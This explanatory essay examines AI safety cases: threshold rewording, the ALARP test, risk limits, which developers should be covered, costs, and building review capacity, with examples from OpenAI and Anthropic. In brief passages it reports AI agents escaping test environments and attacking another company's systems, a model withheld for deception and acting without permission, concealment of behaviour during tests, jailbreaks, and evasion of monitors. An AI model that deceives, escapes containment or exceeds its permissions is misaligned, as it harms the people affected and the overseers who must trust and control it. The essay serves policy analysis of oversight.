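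The rewording changed the threshold only if the two versions would classify some model differently. A model that halved the time a state's weapons experts needed, but could not replace a leading specialist, would have crossed the threshold in version 2.2. It seems that it would not cross the current one. Anthropic could answer that its evaluators still look for acceleration, and the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 described the assessment as covering models that "meaningfully accelerate expert researchers". But the stated reason for clearing Opus 5.5 is that its failures limit its ability to substitute for scarce experts, and that reason alone does not show whether the model would have been cleared under the older wording.

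Advocates can reply that requiring a justification makes such changes visible. If Anthropic had to submit a safety case for Opus 5.5, it would need to explain why a model that greatly accelerates experts is safe enough with the CB-1 safeguards. A reviewer could compare that explanation with the one for the old threshold and ask what new evidence had led the company to change the threshold. Thresholds sometimes need rewriting, particularly when a test proves too vague, and a developer with good evidence should be able to pass this review.

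Outsiders can already see some threshold changes without safety cases. Anthropic discloses changes to its weapons and AI research thresholds in the August Risk Report. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But a company may justify a threshold change by citing clearer wording or commercial pressure, without showing that the risk is still acceptable.

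Visibility also gives little protection if the company can change its definition of acceptable risk at the same time. A regulator could prevent this by setting the risk limit and letting developers set the thresholds. Anthropic could then reword CB-2 whenever it liked, but it would have to show that any model the change exempted from stronger safeguards stayed within the regulator's limit.

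## Matching the effort of assurance to the size of the risk

A regulator who sets a limit on risk must still decide how much work to demand from each developer. Full safety cases for every chatbot would waste most of the effort on harmless ones. Advocates reply that the burden should be proportionate to the risk, which involves three separate decisions:

- **Coverage:** which companies and models need a safety case at all.
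- **Depth:** how detailed the argument must be, and how strong its evidence.
- **Risk reduction:** how much a company must spend on making its system safer.

A law can be proportionate to risk in one respect but not in another. For example, it might exempt small companies but demand the same 500-page document from all the others. British safety law addresses proportionality most fully for risk reduction, through the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test.

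### Gross disproportion

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner can leave the risk in place only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to it. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost counts for less as the risk grows.

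The test favours safety, because a measure is still compulsory if it costs slightly more than its benefit is worth. HSE infers from Tucker's remark that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit should rise with the risk, though it acknowledges that no authoritative case law settles this. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and came before the 1974 Act that HSE enforces.

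The courts have not said what ratio of costs to benefits counts as gross, and HSE has no formula. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives some rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. These rules allow a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

The following example is invented, except for those factors. The owner of a chemical store beside a housing estate is considering an automatic shut-off valve.

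- Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak that would kill 20 people, so the expected number of deaths is 0.002 a year.
- The valve would stop nine leaks in ten. Over its 25-year life it would prevent 0.045 expected deaths.
- At £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £90,000.
- The valve costs £250,000, or about 2.8 times the benefit.

With a factor of 2, the owner must spend up to £180,000, so it can refuse to buy the valve. With a factor of 10, the limit rises to £900,000 and the owner must buy it. Discounting future benefits at HSE's effective rate of 1.5% a year would reduce the £90,000 to about £75,000 but would not change either decision. The £2 million is a little more than the £1.65 million in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document on major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn.

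HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* subtracts the owner's gains from the cost, which can change the result. If the valve also saved £100,000 worth of chemicals, its net cost would be £150,000, about 1.7 times the benefit, and the owner would have to buy it even with a factor of 2.

HSE also limits how a company can use cost-benefit analysis. The analysis cannot be the company's only argument, and the company cannot use it to undermine established good practice. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. Whether the company can afford the measure doesn't matter, because HSE wants to hold all companies to the same standard.

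### The tolerability limits

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. For broadly acceptable risks, it usually asks for no further action unless a reasonably practicable improvement is available. People tolerate the risks between these two regions for the sake of their benefits, provided that the company keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them periodically.

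The upper limit is a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. Even dangerous industries are usually well below the limit for workers. In 1999–2000 the death rate was about 1 in 21,000 among construction workers and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas. So in practice, more improvements come from the ALARP test than from the limits.

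These limits would be a poor choice for frontier AI because they protect individuals, such as the person living closest to a chemical plant. If a chatbot exposed everyone in a country of 70 million to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, it would kill about 7,000 people a year without exceeding the limit for any of them. The British limits for nuclear risk also do not apply unchanged to other industries, according to a document published by ONR, the country's nuclear regulator.

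HSE takes account of accidents that kill many people at once. It thinks society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. It is hard to say how much more averse, and according to the withdrawn chemical guidance, research had questioned including such an aversion in the calculations. An AI regulator would need to set its own limit for large accidents.

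### One in ten million

The illustrative objective from Buhl and colleagues sets such a limit by requiring the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to stay below one in ten million.

If every such event killed exactly 1,000 people, a system at the limit would cause 0.0001 expected deaths a year, or one every 10,000 years. But the objective sets no upper bound on the size of the event. Expected deaths would be 0.1 a year if the event killed a million people, and 800 a year if it killed all eight billion. The objective also does not cover smaller events. A chatbot that caused 900 deaths every year in separate accidents would meet it. A regulator would therefore need further limits, with a lower permitted probability for larger events.

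Nobody could show from operating experience that a system meets the objective. If events occur at random, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without one to be 95% confident that the yearly rate is below one in ten million. A thousand identical systems running at the same time would still need 30,000 years.

The developer could instead break the danger into steps and estimate the chance of each. Suppose it puts the chance that a capable group attempts a biological attack in a given year at 1 in 10. It then puts the chance that the group turns to Juniper at 1 in 10, that the group gets past the safeguards at 1 in 100, that Juniper's help makes the difference at 1 in 100, and that the police fail to stop the attack at 1 in 10. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million.

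The result is only as accurate as the estimates, and the steps are probably not independent. A group skilled enough to get past the safeguards is also more likely to use the help well and avoid the police. The argument might also contain an unnoticed mistake. If the chance of a serious mistake is 1 in 1,000, and the yearly risk given such a mistake is 1 in 1,000, that possibility alone adds a yearly risk of 1 in a million, which is ten times the limit.

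A developer cannot currently show that a frontier system meets this objective, except perhaps one too weak to cause serious worry. Buhl and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they expect developers to move from cruder objectives towards direct measures of risk as methods improve. The number is still useful for showing how far a cruder objective falls short.

### Trying the ALARP test on a chatbot

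A regulator could apply the ALARP test to AI as well as setting a limit. Suppose Juniper's developer is considering a monitoring system that costs £500,000 a year and would halve the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. If each death is again valued at £2 million, whether the test requires the system depends on how likely an attack is without it.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Expected deaths prevented a year | Value of the benefit | Cost divided by benefit | Must the developer adopt it? |
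|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | £1 million | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | £100,000 | 5 | Yes with a factor of 10, no with a factor of 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 | £10,000 | 50 | No |

HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions in this way, particularly when they want to show that a further measure is unreasonable. If the answer stays the same, the analysis is fairly robust. Here the answer changes. Juniper's developer could hardly rule out any of the three rows, so a company that wanted to avoid the expense could choose the bottom row.

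The calculation also gives odd results below a strict limit. If the chance of this attack were one in ten million, the monitoring would be worth £1,000 a year, and even with a factor of 10 the developer would have to spend no more than £10,000. If the attack would kill ten million people, the same monitoring would be worth £1 million a year and the developer would have to adopt it. The decision would then depend on how bad the worst plausible attack is, which is about as uncertain as its probability.

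A less numerical version of the test is more promising for AI. Under the withdrawn chemical guidance, operators ask "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and then "Why have I not done it?" If a developer's answers to the first question include blocking a known jailbreak, and this would take two days' work, the developer should clearly do it, even without knowing the probability of an attack.

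Relying on good practice could also avoid a lot of calculation. According to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*, inspectors may accept relevant good practice in place of some or all of the weighing of risk against sacrifice. But HSE warns that industries with safety case regimes are particularly likely to lack good practice covering every risk. Frontier AI has even less good practice to draw on, so for now its developers would have to argue more from first principles than most British companies do.

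HSE also says it could not reject a design on which the "very essence or ethos" of the business depended, though it expects such situations to be rare. Juniper's developer could try to exploit this exception by claiming that open access is the essence of a general-purpose chatbot. An AI regulator that adopted the ALARP test should probably leave this exception out, or at least not let it override the limit on catastrophic risk.

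### A short argument for a weak model

The depth of a safety case can vary much more than the risk limit does. Suppose a company makes Acorn, a small model that writes descriptions of furniture for online shops. Acorn's safety case might fit on two pages. It would show that Acorn fails even the easiest test tasks for cyberattacks and weapons, that further training barely improves its scores, and that it does no better than an older model that has been publicly downloadable for three years. The company needs no evidence about filters or monitoring, because the argument assumes that attackers can remove them.

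Suppose the next version of Juniper passes many of those tasks. Its developer can no longer rely on an inability argument and has to show that its safeguards work. The developer needs to know how many dangerous requests get through, how quickly staff notice misuse, and how well it protects the weights from theft. A new jailbreak could suddenly undermine this evidence, so the developer must also keep collecting it.

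This is a sensible way to distribute effort, but it assumes that a developer can get more assurance by doing more work. Developers can already make reasonable inability arguments, but they lack established methods for supporting the arguments that stronger systems need. Juniper's developer could do ten times as much work as Acorn's and still have a worse argument. Buhl and colleagues accept that a sufficiently advanced system should therefore stay undeployed until someone can make an adequate case for it.

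### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses "BIG" to mean balanced, integrated and grounded. Balance means weighing safety against values such as fairness and privacy, integration means connecting the technical argument to its social and ethical setting, and grounding means keeping to established safety practice, including proportionality. Proportionality means that a safety case needs more detail when the system and its setting are more critical, novel and uncertain.

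The argument has an ethical level at the top, followed by a level for each complete system and then one for the AI models inside it. This lets engineers direct their effort at particular hazards. For example, when an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sudden changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can seriously harm patients. The original model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After the researchers changed what the model learned from and penalised large jumps in dose, the model's rate fell to 8%.

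Engineers can also reduce how much they need to show about the model by changing the system around it. If a simple monitor stops an AI component from sending abrupt commands to a drone's propellers, the safety argument for the component itself may not need to be as demanding. Similarly, Juniper's developer could make its safety argument easier by selling the model only as part of a tool for summarising invoices, with no way for customers to type in their own questions.

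For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues adapt the kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues described. For each capability, the developer argues either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues also describe an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the British and American AI safety institutes, in which the American testers found that jailbreaks could get the model to help with potentially harmful requests. A similar result would hardly matter to Acorn's safety case, since Acorn cannot give dangerous help, but it could defeat a case that depended on a stronger model refusing harmful requests.

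Proportionality in the BIG argument also concerns who bears the risk. The ALARP calculation adds up deaths regardless of who dies. Habli and colleagues want the developer to show that benefits and remaining risks are shared fairly, and that no group bears the risk without benefiting. Juniper would struggle to meet this requirement, because some possible victims of a biological attack will never have used a chatbot.

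The BIG argument offers no scale for deciding how detailed a safety case should be. Frontier models are nearly always novel and uncertain, so almost every one would need a very detailed case on those grounds. A narrow use should reduce the work, but only partly. Habli and colleagues think some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting, and they want developers to show with high confidence that their models lack them. Even the invoice tool would need that part of the argument.

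### Confining the duty to a few companies

Legislators can avoid much of the problem of how deep assurance should go by covering only a few companies. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes covering a developer if its models require more than 10^25 operations to train and it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation.

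The invented companies below show how the conditions combine.

| Company | Training operations | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 3 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| Birch | 3 × 10^25 | $200 million | $400 million | No |
| Cedar | 3 × 10^25 | None | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| Elm | 5 × 10^24 | $20 billion | $5 billion | No |

The spending condition is useful because it covers Cedar, a well-funded company with nothing to sell yet, which a limit based only on revenue would miss. Roll Call reports that a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, defines large frontier developers as those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

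Leaving Birch out is harder to justify, because its model might be as dangerous as Ash's. Anthropic has explained such limits as a way to avoid burdening startups and smaller developers whose models carry little risk of catastrophe. That is a good reason to exempt Acorn's maker, but Birch isn't necessarily low-risk just because it is small. Anthropic's earlier proposal might have covered Birch. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, in July 2025 Anthropic suggested a limit of around $100 million in revenue, or around $1 billion in research or capital spending.

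Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. It says a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. The reviews would help only if the agency noticed companies like Birch before they released something dangerous.

The framework also matches the depth of assurance to the risk to some extent. A covered developer would have to publish risk reports twice a year, but it would have to publish a system card for a new model only if the model was materially more capable in one of four risk areas than any the developer had already deployed, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. These documents would not amount to a full safety case, because the framework sets no numerical limit on risk that the developer would have to argue it meets.

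### What a safety case costs

Buhl and colleagues distinguish the cost of any improvements in risk management a company needs before it can write a convincing safety case from the cost of keeping records and turning them into an argument. They think the first cost should be small for companies that already keep their promises to manage severe risks. They don't give a figure for either.

The nearest cost figure comes from the offshore oil industry, which researchers expected to spend £1.19 billion to £1.36 billion by the end of 1995 because of the safety case regulations. That is around £6 million for each of the 217 installations that MPs discussed in 1990, though the total probably includes engineering work as well as paperwork. The figure is a weak guide to AI costs because AI developers have no steel structures to replace but may have to invent their tests.

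For a rough idea, suppose 20 people work on Juniper's safety case for six months and each costs the company $500,000 a year. The total is $5 million, or 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget. For a company with a $20 million budget, the same $5 million would be a quarter of the budget.

Delay could cost more than the staff do. If Juniper would earn $500 million a year, each month of waiting for a reviewer would cost about $42 million in revenue. HSE counts lost production as part of the sacrifice, so an AI developer could reasonably ask a regulator to count delay too. The developer would then have to subtract any gains from that cost, such as savings from fewer expensive accidents.

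### Choosing the depth before knowing the risk

This seems circular, because the depth of a safety case is supposed to depend on the risk, but a developer writes the safety case partly to find out what the risk is. Acorn's maker, for example, may call its model harmless because it has never looked very hard for harm.

Advocates can answer that a quick test is often enough to decide whether a more thorough one is necessary. In chemical regulation, full quantitative assessments took a lot of time and expertise, and operators were reluctant to do them, so HSE developed quick tools that combined the largest number of people an accident could kill with how often it might happen. The rough result helped inspectors decide what kind of risk assessment to expect, how much justification to require, and which disproportion factor to use.

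Suppose 100 companies each have a new model, and ten of the models are dangerous. A week of screening flags nine of those ten, along with 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Only those 27 companies then need to write full safety cases, but the company with the tenth dangerous model writes only a short one. The regulator could lower the threshold for flagging models to catch the tenth, but more companies with harmless models would then have to write full safety cases.

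Screening is harder for AI than for chemicals. An inspector who knows how much chlorine a site holds can estimate the worst accident, but nobody knows the largest number of people a frontier model could help to kill. A quick test may also miss abilities that better prompting would reveal. A regulator could therefore require the full safety case whenever the screening is inconclusive.

Developers can also revise the depth of assurance as they learn more. If they sketch the argument during development, as Buhl and colleagues advise, they can use the gaps in it to decide where more work is needed. In the nuclear industry, regulators commonly comment on early drafts. A developer who keeps a hazard log from the start, as Feakins and colleagues want, can also use it to make the first decision about depth.

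These replies work well for models far behind the frontier, which regulators can compare with older ones that people have used for years. At the frontier, regulators would require a full safety case for almost every model they screened. The circularity matters little there, because they don't need a precise estimate of the risk to know that a full case is necessary.

### Whether large companies would benefit

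A heavy fixed cost favours companies that can spread it over more revenue, and large developers might welcome a rule that kept smaller rivals out. Limits like Anthropic's reduce this danger by exempting most small companies. But they could discourage growth, since a company that crossed the revenue limit would take on all the duties at once.

Buhl and colleagues suggest templates and industry guidance for smaller companies that a law covers. The cyber template is one example. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts claims and arguments into reusable types, including comparative arguments and claims that a system is safe only under certain constraints. A company with three safety staff could start from these instead of inventing its own structure.

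A template reduces the work of writing a safety case but not the testing it requires. Birch could fill in every heading in an afternoon and still need a study with dozens of volunteers to support one of the claims. Templates that are easy to fill in may also encourage the paperwork culture that critics of safety cases already complain about.

HSE's refusal to consider a company's finances suggests that a government wanting more competition would do better to pay for Birch's tests, or let a public institute run them, than to lower the standard. Birch would still have to meet the same limit as Ash. If Birch cannot afford to find out whether its model is safe, exempting it would shift the burden to the people the model might harm.

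## Building capacity by starting with imperfect safety cases

Birch, the invented small developer, would struggle with inexperience as well as cost. Nobody there has written a safety case before, and the official who received its first one might never have reviewed one. The largest AI companies and the regulators who might oversee them have little more experience. Many advocates of safety cases see this as a reason to start now, with safety cases that everyone knows to be flawed, while some people would rather wait until the method is mature.

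Their argument has four premises:

1. People learn to write and review safety cases mainly by doing it.
2. Beginners' mistakes cost less while models are less dangerous.
3. Much of what beginners learn will still apply to more capable models.
4. Learning takes long enough that anyone who waits for dangerous models will have started too late.

A rough calculation illustrates the second premise. Suppose one safety case in five has a serious flaw, and that a new reviewer misses half of these flaws while an experienced one misses a fifth. Ten cases would then contain two serious flaws on average, of which the new reviewer would miss 1 and the experienced reviewer 0.4. If each missed flaw causes expected damage of $10 million with today's models and $1 billion with models a few years from now, the 0.6 extra flaws that the new reviewer misses would cost $6 million now or $600 million later.

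The premise was easier to accept in 2024, when AISI judged that existing models could not cause an irreversible loss of human control. Since then, AI agents have broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The safest time to practise has probably passed, but practising now is still safer than practising later if models keep getting more dangerous.

### What developers and reviewers have to build

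Assurance capacity means the staff, methods and routines needed to write safety cases or to review them. The two sides need different things.

| | Developer | Regulator or outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Engineers who can turn test results into an argument, and colleagues who are free to attack it | People who know enough about models to notice a missing claim |
| Routines | A stage in each project when the draft is due, and a rule about who can stop the work | Deadlines, two independent readings of each case, secure storage for confidential evidence |
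| Shared templates | Standard forms for common arguments, with their known weaknesses | Guidance on how much support each type of claim needs |
| Record | Old safety cases, the forecasts in them, and what happened afterwards | Past decisions and the reasons for them |

A government with enough money could hire the staff and copy the templates within a year or so, but it could not buy a record of past decisions. If five companies each released four frontier models a year, a regulator would see 20 safety cases annually, and fewer if it looked only at models that were much more capable than their predecessors. Having so few cases to learn from each year is a reason to start reviewing them early.

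Some of the reviewing capacity may grow outside government. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed two Californian bills that had passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision. According to Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, one would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and the other would create registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Such a body would be well placed to maintain shared templates, but a record of decisions kept by the three companies would be less useful to the public than one kept by a regulator.

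There is little direct evidence that practice makes people better at writing or reviewing safety cases. Offshore managers said that writing safety cases had made them think harder about their risks, but nobody tested whether their second safety cases were better than their first. The premise is plausible mainly because it is true of most skilled work. It is least certain for reviewers, who may go for years without finding out whether a safety case they approved was wrong. A reviewer who accepts a risk estimate of one in ten million will almost certainly see no catastrophe, even if the true risk is one in a thousand.

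### Sketches for models that do not exist yet

AISI started its programme of sketching safety cases to practise before dangerous models arrived. A sketch sets out the arguments and evidence that researchers would expect to need for a particular safety method, even though some of that evidence doesn't exist. The programme focused on risks from loss of control and from highly autonomous AI systems.

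In 2024 AISI gave two main reasons for starting well before anyone could write a full safety case. First, a sketch shows which evidence is missing, so researchers can start work on it. Second, AISI expected many of the lessons to carry over even if the details of the safety methods change, though it added that experience with less capable models would be "helpful but insufficient".

AISI wanted the sketches to be detailed, even if that meant guessing. Suppose a researcher writes that "monitoring will prevent the model from escaping". A critic can do little except doubt it. If the researcher instead writes that a second model checks every action, and that a red team failed to get past it in two weeks, the critic can object that two weeks is too short, or ask whether the team could try again after each failure. The guessed details make the sketch less widely applicable, so AISI thought the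 field also needed more general templates.

The collaborators included two frontier developers and several research groups. Apollo Research worked on evaluating models' internal workings, Redwood Research on methods for controlling models that might be untrustworthy, and the Centre for the Governance of AI on kinds of evidence. AISI hoped to publish sketches wherever it could, so that companies, academics and civil society groups could inspect and build on them. It did not expect the 2024 sketches to inspire much confidence.

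Part of this plan has worked. The cyber template that Goemans and colleagues published in 2024 is of the more general kind, and both Barrett and colleagues and Feakins and colleagues later found fault with its branch on novel attacks. These critics had not written the argument, and they could find its flaws only because Goemans and colleagues had published an imperfect version.

The programme has done less to make full safety cases possible. In 2025, AISI researchers still thought that nobody could write one, and they had largely gained a clearer list of open problems. That list is useful, but it would not have been enough for a regulator who had to decide about a model that year.

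The sketches also show which lessons are likely to carry over. A team that has practised with inability arguments will know how to record doubts, when to call in outsiders and how long a review takes. But it will not have learned to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, because its earlier models could not hide them. The third premise is therefore fairly well supported for routines but much weaker for technical judgement.

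### Receiving safety cases before having the power to block

A safety case sketch gives researchers practice but gives regulators very little, because no company is waiting for a decision. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could start by receiving safety cases for real systems without being able to stop a release.

Suppose the developer of Juniper, the hypothetical chatbot, files its safety case and releases the system the same day. Over the next three months, two officials read the case separately. Both notice that a study with only four specialists is the evidence for a crucial claim, that a system which fails the test tasks could not give real help with a weapon. They tell the company, and its next safety case includes a study with 20 specialists. The review has not delayed the release, but the officials have learned where to look for weaknesses in a safety case, and the company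 has learned what evidence they will ask for when they have the power to refuse a release.

The drawback is that Juniper was on sale for those three months with a gap in its safety argument. If the system was dangerous, the officials could not have intervened. That is acceptable only while the risk from current models is low, so the proposal depends heavily on the second premise.

A less obvious drawback is that companies may not try very hard. HSE, which reviewed the first offshore safety cases, thought that oil companies had worked harder on their assessments because they knew a regulator would probe them. An AI company has less reason to work hard if the regulator cannot refuse its safety case. Its early safety cases might be less thorough than those it would write under pressure, so officials would get less practice at assessing the kind they will eventually need to judge. Publishing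 the officials' comments would help, because a company might still fear embarrassment.

### The first offshore safety cases

The British offshore regime had something like a practice phase, though with a fixed end. The regulations took effect in May 1993, and existing platforms could keep producing oil until the deadline in November 1995 while their operators wrote safety cases and HSE reviewed them.

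Reviewing the safety cases was a lot of work for a new system. If there were still about 217 installations, as in 1990, HSE had to accept an average of seven safety cases a month to finish on time, each for a structure that might house hundreds of people. The AI regulator imagined above would have to handle fewer than two a month.

HSE could build on existing practice, because major chemical sites on land had been producing safety cases since the 1980s, and nuclear plants for longer. An AI regulator could bring in people from those industries. They would know how to run a review, but they would have no earlier decisions about AI systems to consult.

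The deadline is one of two features of the first round that deserve copying. Every operator knew the date after which it would have to shut its platform if its safety case was inadequate, so nobody could treat the early drafts as a formality. Buhl's first phase would need a similar date in the law. Without one, a temporary arrangement that suited the companies could easily last a decade.

HSE also studied the first round of safety cases while it was still recent, but it compared risk figures only from those that contained enough numbers. A regulator that wants to learn from a first round of AI safety cases should decide beforehand which figures every company must report. Otherwise, as HSE found, it may be unable to compare much of what it collects.

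The first round also produced waste. Drilling companies complained, fairly, that they had to write separate safety cases for identical rigs. A regulator can fix this kind of problem after hearing about it a few times.

### Karnofsky's case for releasing early

Karnofsky (2024) makes the general argument for starting with imperfect practices in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. He points out that AI companies release early versions of their products without waiting for a complete analysis, see what goes wrong and improve them. He wants the companies to develop their risk management the same way.

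Karnofsky favors starting with imperfect safety cases because a mature understanding of AI risks could take decades, judging by other industries, and some of the evidence may not exist until the danger does. For example, to measure how much an AI system could help someone make a chemical weapon, researchers would ideally study a system capable of giving that help, and by then the risk might already be significant. Some people conclude that AI development should stop until risk management is mature, and others that regulation should wait while development continues. Karnofsky finds both options unappealing and unrealistic.

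If-then commitments are promises to add particular safeguards if a model turns out to have a particular capability. Karnofsky compares them to a minimum viable product, the simplest version a company can release and learn from. Safety frameworks are built around these commitments. Google DeepMind, for instance, described its first framework in 2024 as exploratory and expected it to change a great deal.

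The comparison fits safety cases less well than it fits frameworks. Karnofsky accepts that early practices will often be under-explained and under-justified. A framework can still be useful in that state. For example, if a company promises to protect its model weights at a certain threshold, the protection is worth having even if the company gives little reason for it. But the whole purpose of a safety case is to give reasons, so an under-justified one has failed at its purpose.

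A developer can, however, release an incomplete argument without drawing the conclusion that the missing parts were meant to support. In Juniper's first safety case, the developer might present good evidence that the chatbot fails the test tasks, admit that nobody has checked whether the tasks resemble real weapons work, and conclude nothing further. The company's managers could still decide to release Juniper, but they would be choosing to accept an unknown risk, and the document would record it.

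### OpenAI's guidelines and what happened next

OpenAI is now the clearest example of a company starting before the method is mature. When it called for structured safety documentation in September 2026, it admitted that it was still working on the framework. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, not internal or external deployment, and that OpenAI invited outside comment.

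The guidelines also describe a review process. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, it works roughly as follows:

1. The training team completes the safety documentation before it starts or continues a run.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the argument. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
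4. Internal oversight bodies can see the documentation, and auditors get enough access to check that it is valid.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company puts into effect a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and the company takes this into account in performance reviews. That should make leaders take the document seriously, but it might also make them reluctant to admit that an argument they approved has failed.

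Much of this is sensible, and the dissent report is the best part because it gives somebody the job of disagreeing. The vetoes are harder to assess. If each of three reviewers had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one spotted it. But they would read the same documents, work for the same company and probably want the same model to succeed. If they always noticed or missed the same things, three vetoes would catch no more flaws than one. thezvi would extend the veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, to avoid concentrating it at one level of management. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

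By 18 November, seven weeks later, OpenAI was saying it had already introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

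Seven weeks is very quick compared with the 30 months that offshore operators had, which supports Karnofsky's view that a company can apply its usual speed to risk management. But OpenAI started late. It tightened its procedures after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and began practising on some of the most capable models in the world. Under the argument for building capacity, a company should make its beginner's mistakes on weaker models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included versions of the idea in their frameworks two years earlier.

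Outside assessors are also getting some practice. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment evaluations.

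Apollo's assignment comes closest to reviewing a safety case. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that a team of six will spend four months inside the company assessing four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
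- The developer could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough to be proved false, and Apollo will publish two reports on what it finds. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, but it can disclose any refusal to confirm. This is a reasonable compromise for a first attempt, though thezvi considers the arrangement weaker than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

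### What weak early cases might do

Critics worry that bad early safety cases will become the standard. Suppose the first company to file supports its main claim with a laboratory trial of 40 people, and the regulator raises no objection. The second company runs a trial of the same size and cites the first as precedent. By the time a sixth company files, a demand for 140 volunteers will look like a change in the rules. During a disclosure phase, companies may treat the regulator's silence as acceptance, even though it does not formally accept anything. Advocates can answer that the regulator should list the gaps in every early safety case that it would not tolerate once it can reject cases. That would work if the officials are willing to be unpopular. If a company reviews its own cases, nobody outside the company keeps such a list.

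A weak safety case could also make people feel safer than they are. The term "safety case", which Feakins and colleagues have complained that researchers use too loosely, makes this more likely because it suggests the sort of document a nuclear operator would produce. OpenAI was open about the difference in September, but in November it wrote that its new requirements gave it greater confidence to move forward safely. A reader who saw only the November statement might imagine a much stronger safety case. Listing the unsupported claims on the first page would reduce this risk. Someone other than the author should write that page, because authors easily overlook evidence against their own conclusions.

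The most damaging possibility is that safety cases change nothing. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company will sometimes hold back a model, but not that a safety case was the reason. According to thezvi, OpenAI scrapped the release because internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI published its guidelines on the day the news came out, but they cover training, not release.

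People who have left OpenAI give further reason for doubt. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He wrote that AI companies are not nearly careful enough, and that people need to look deeper than rules and laws and talk about culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes his essay and goes further, arguing that rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture because people determined to game them will succeed. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers around the same time. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the researchers warned the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI says the researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed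 anyone for raising concerns.

Whoever is right about the dismissals, the departures matter for capacity because most of what a company learns from its early safety cases is in the heads of the people who wrote and criticised them. OpenAI lost an experienced author of safety reports and three people who might have written dissent reports, just as it was introducing a new kind of document and a new duty to dissent. If the remaining staff think that dissent is risky, they will soften their criticism in the reports.

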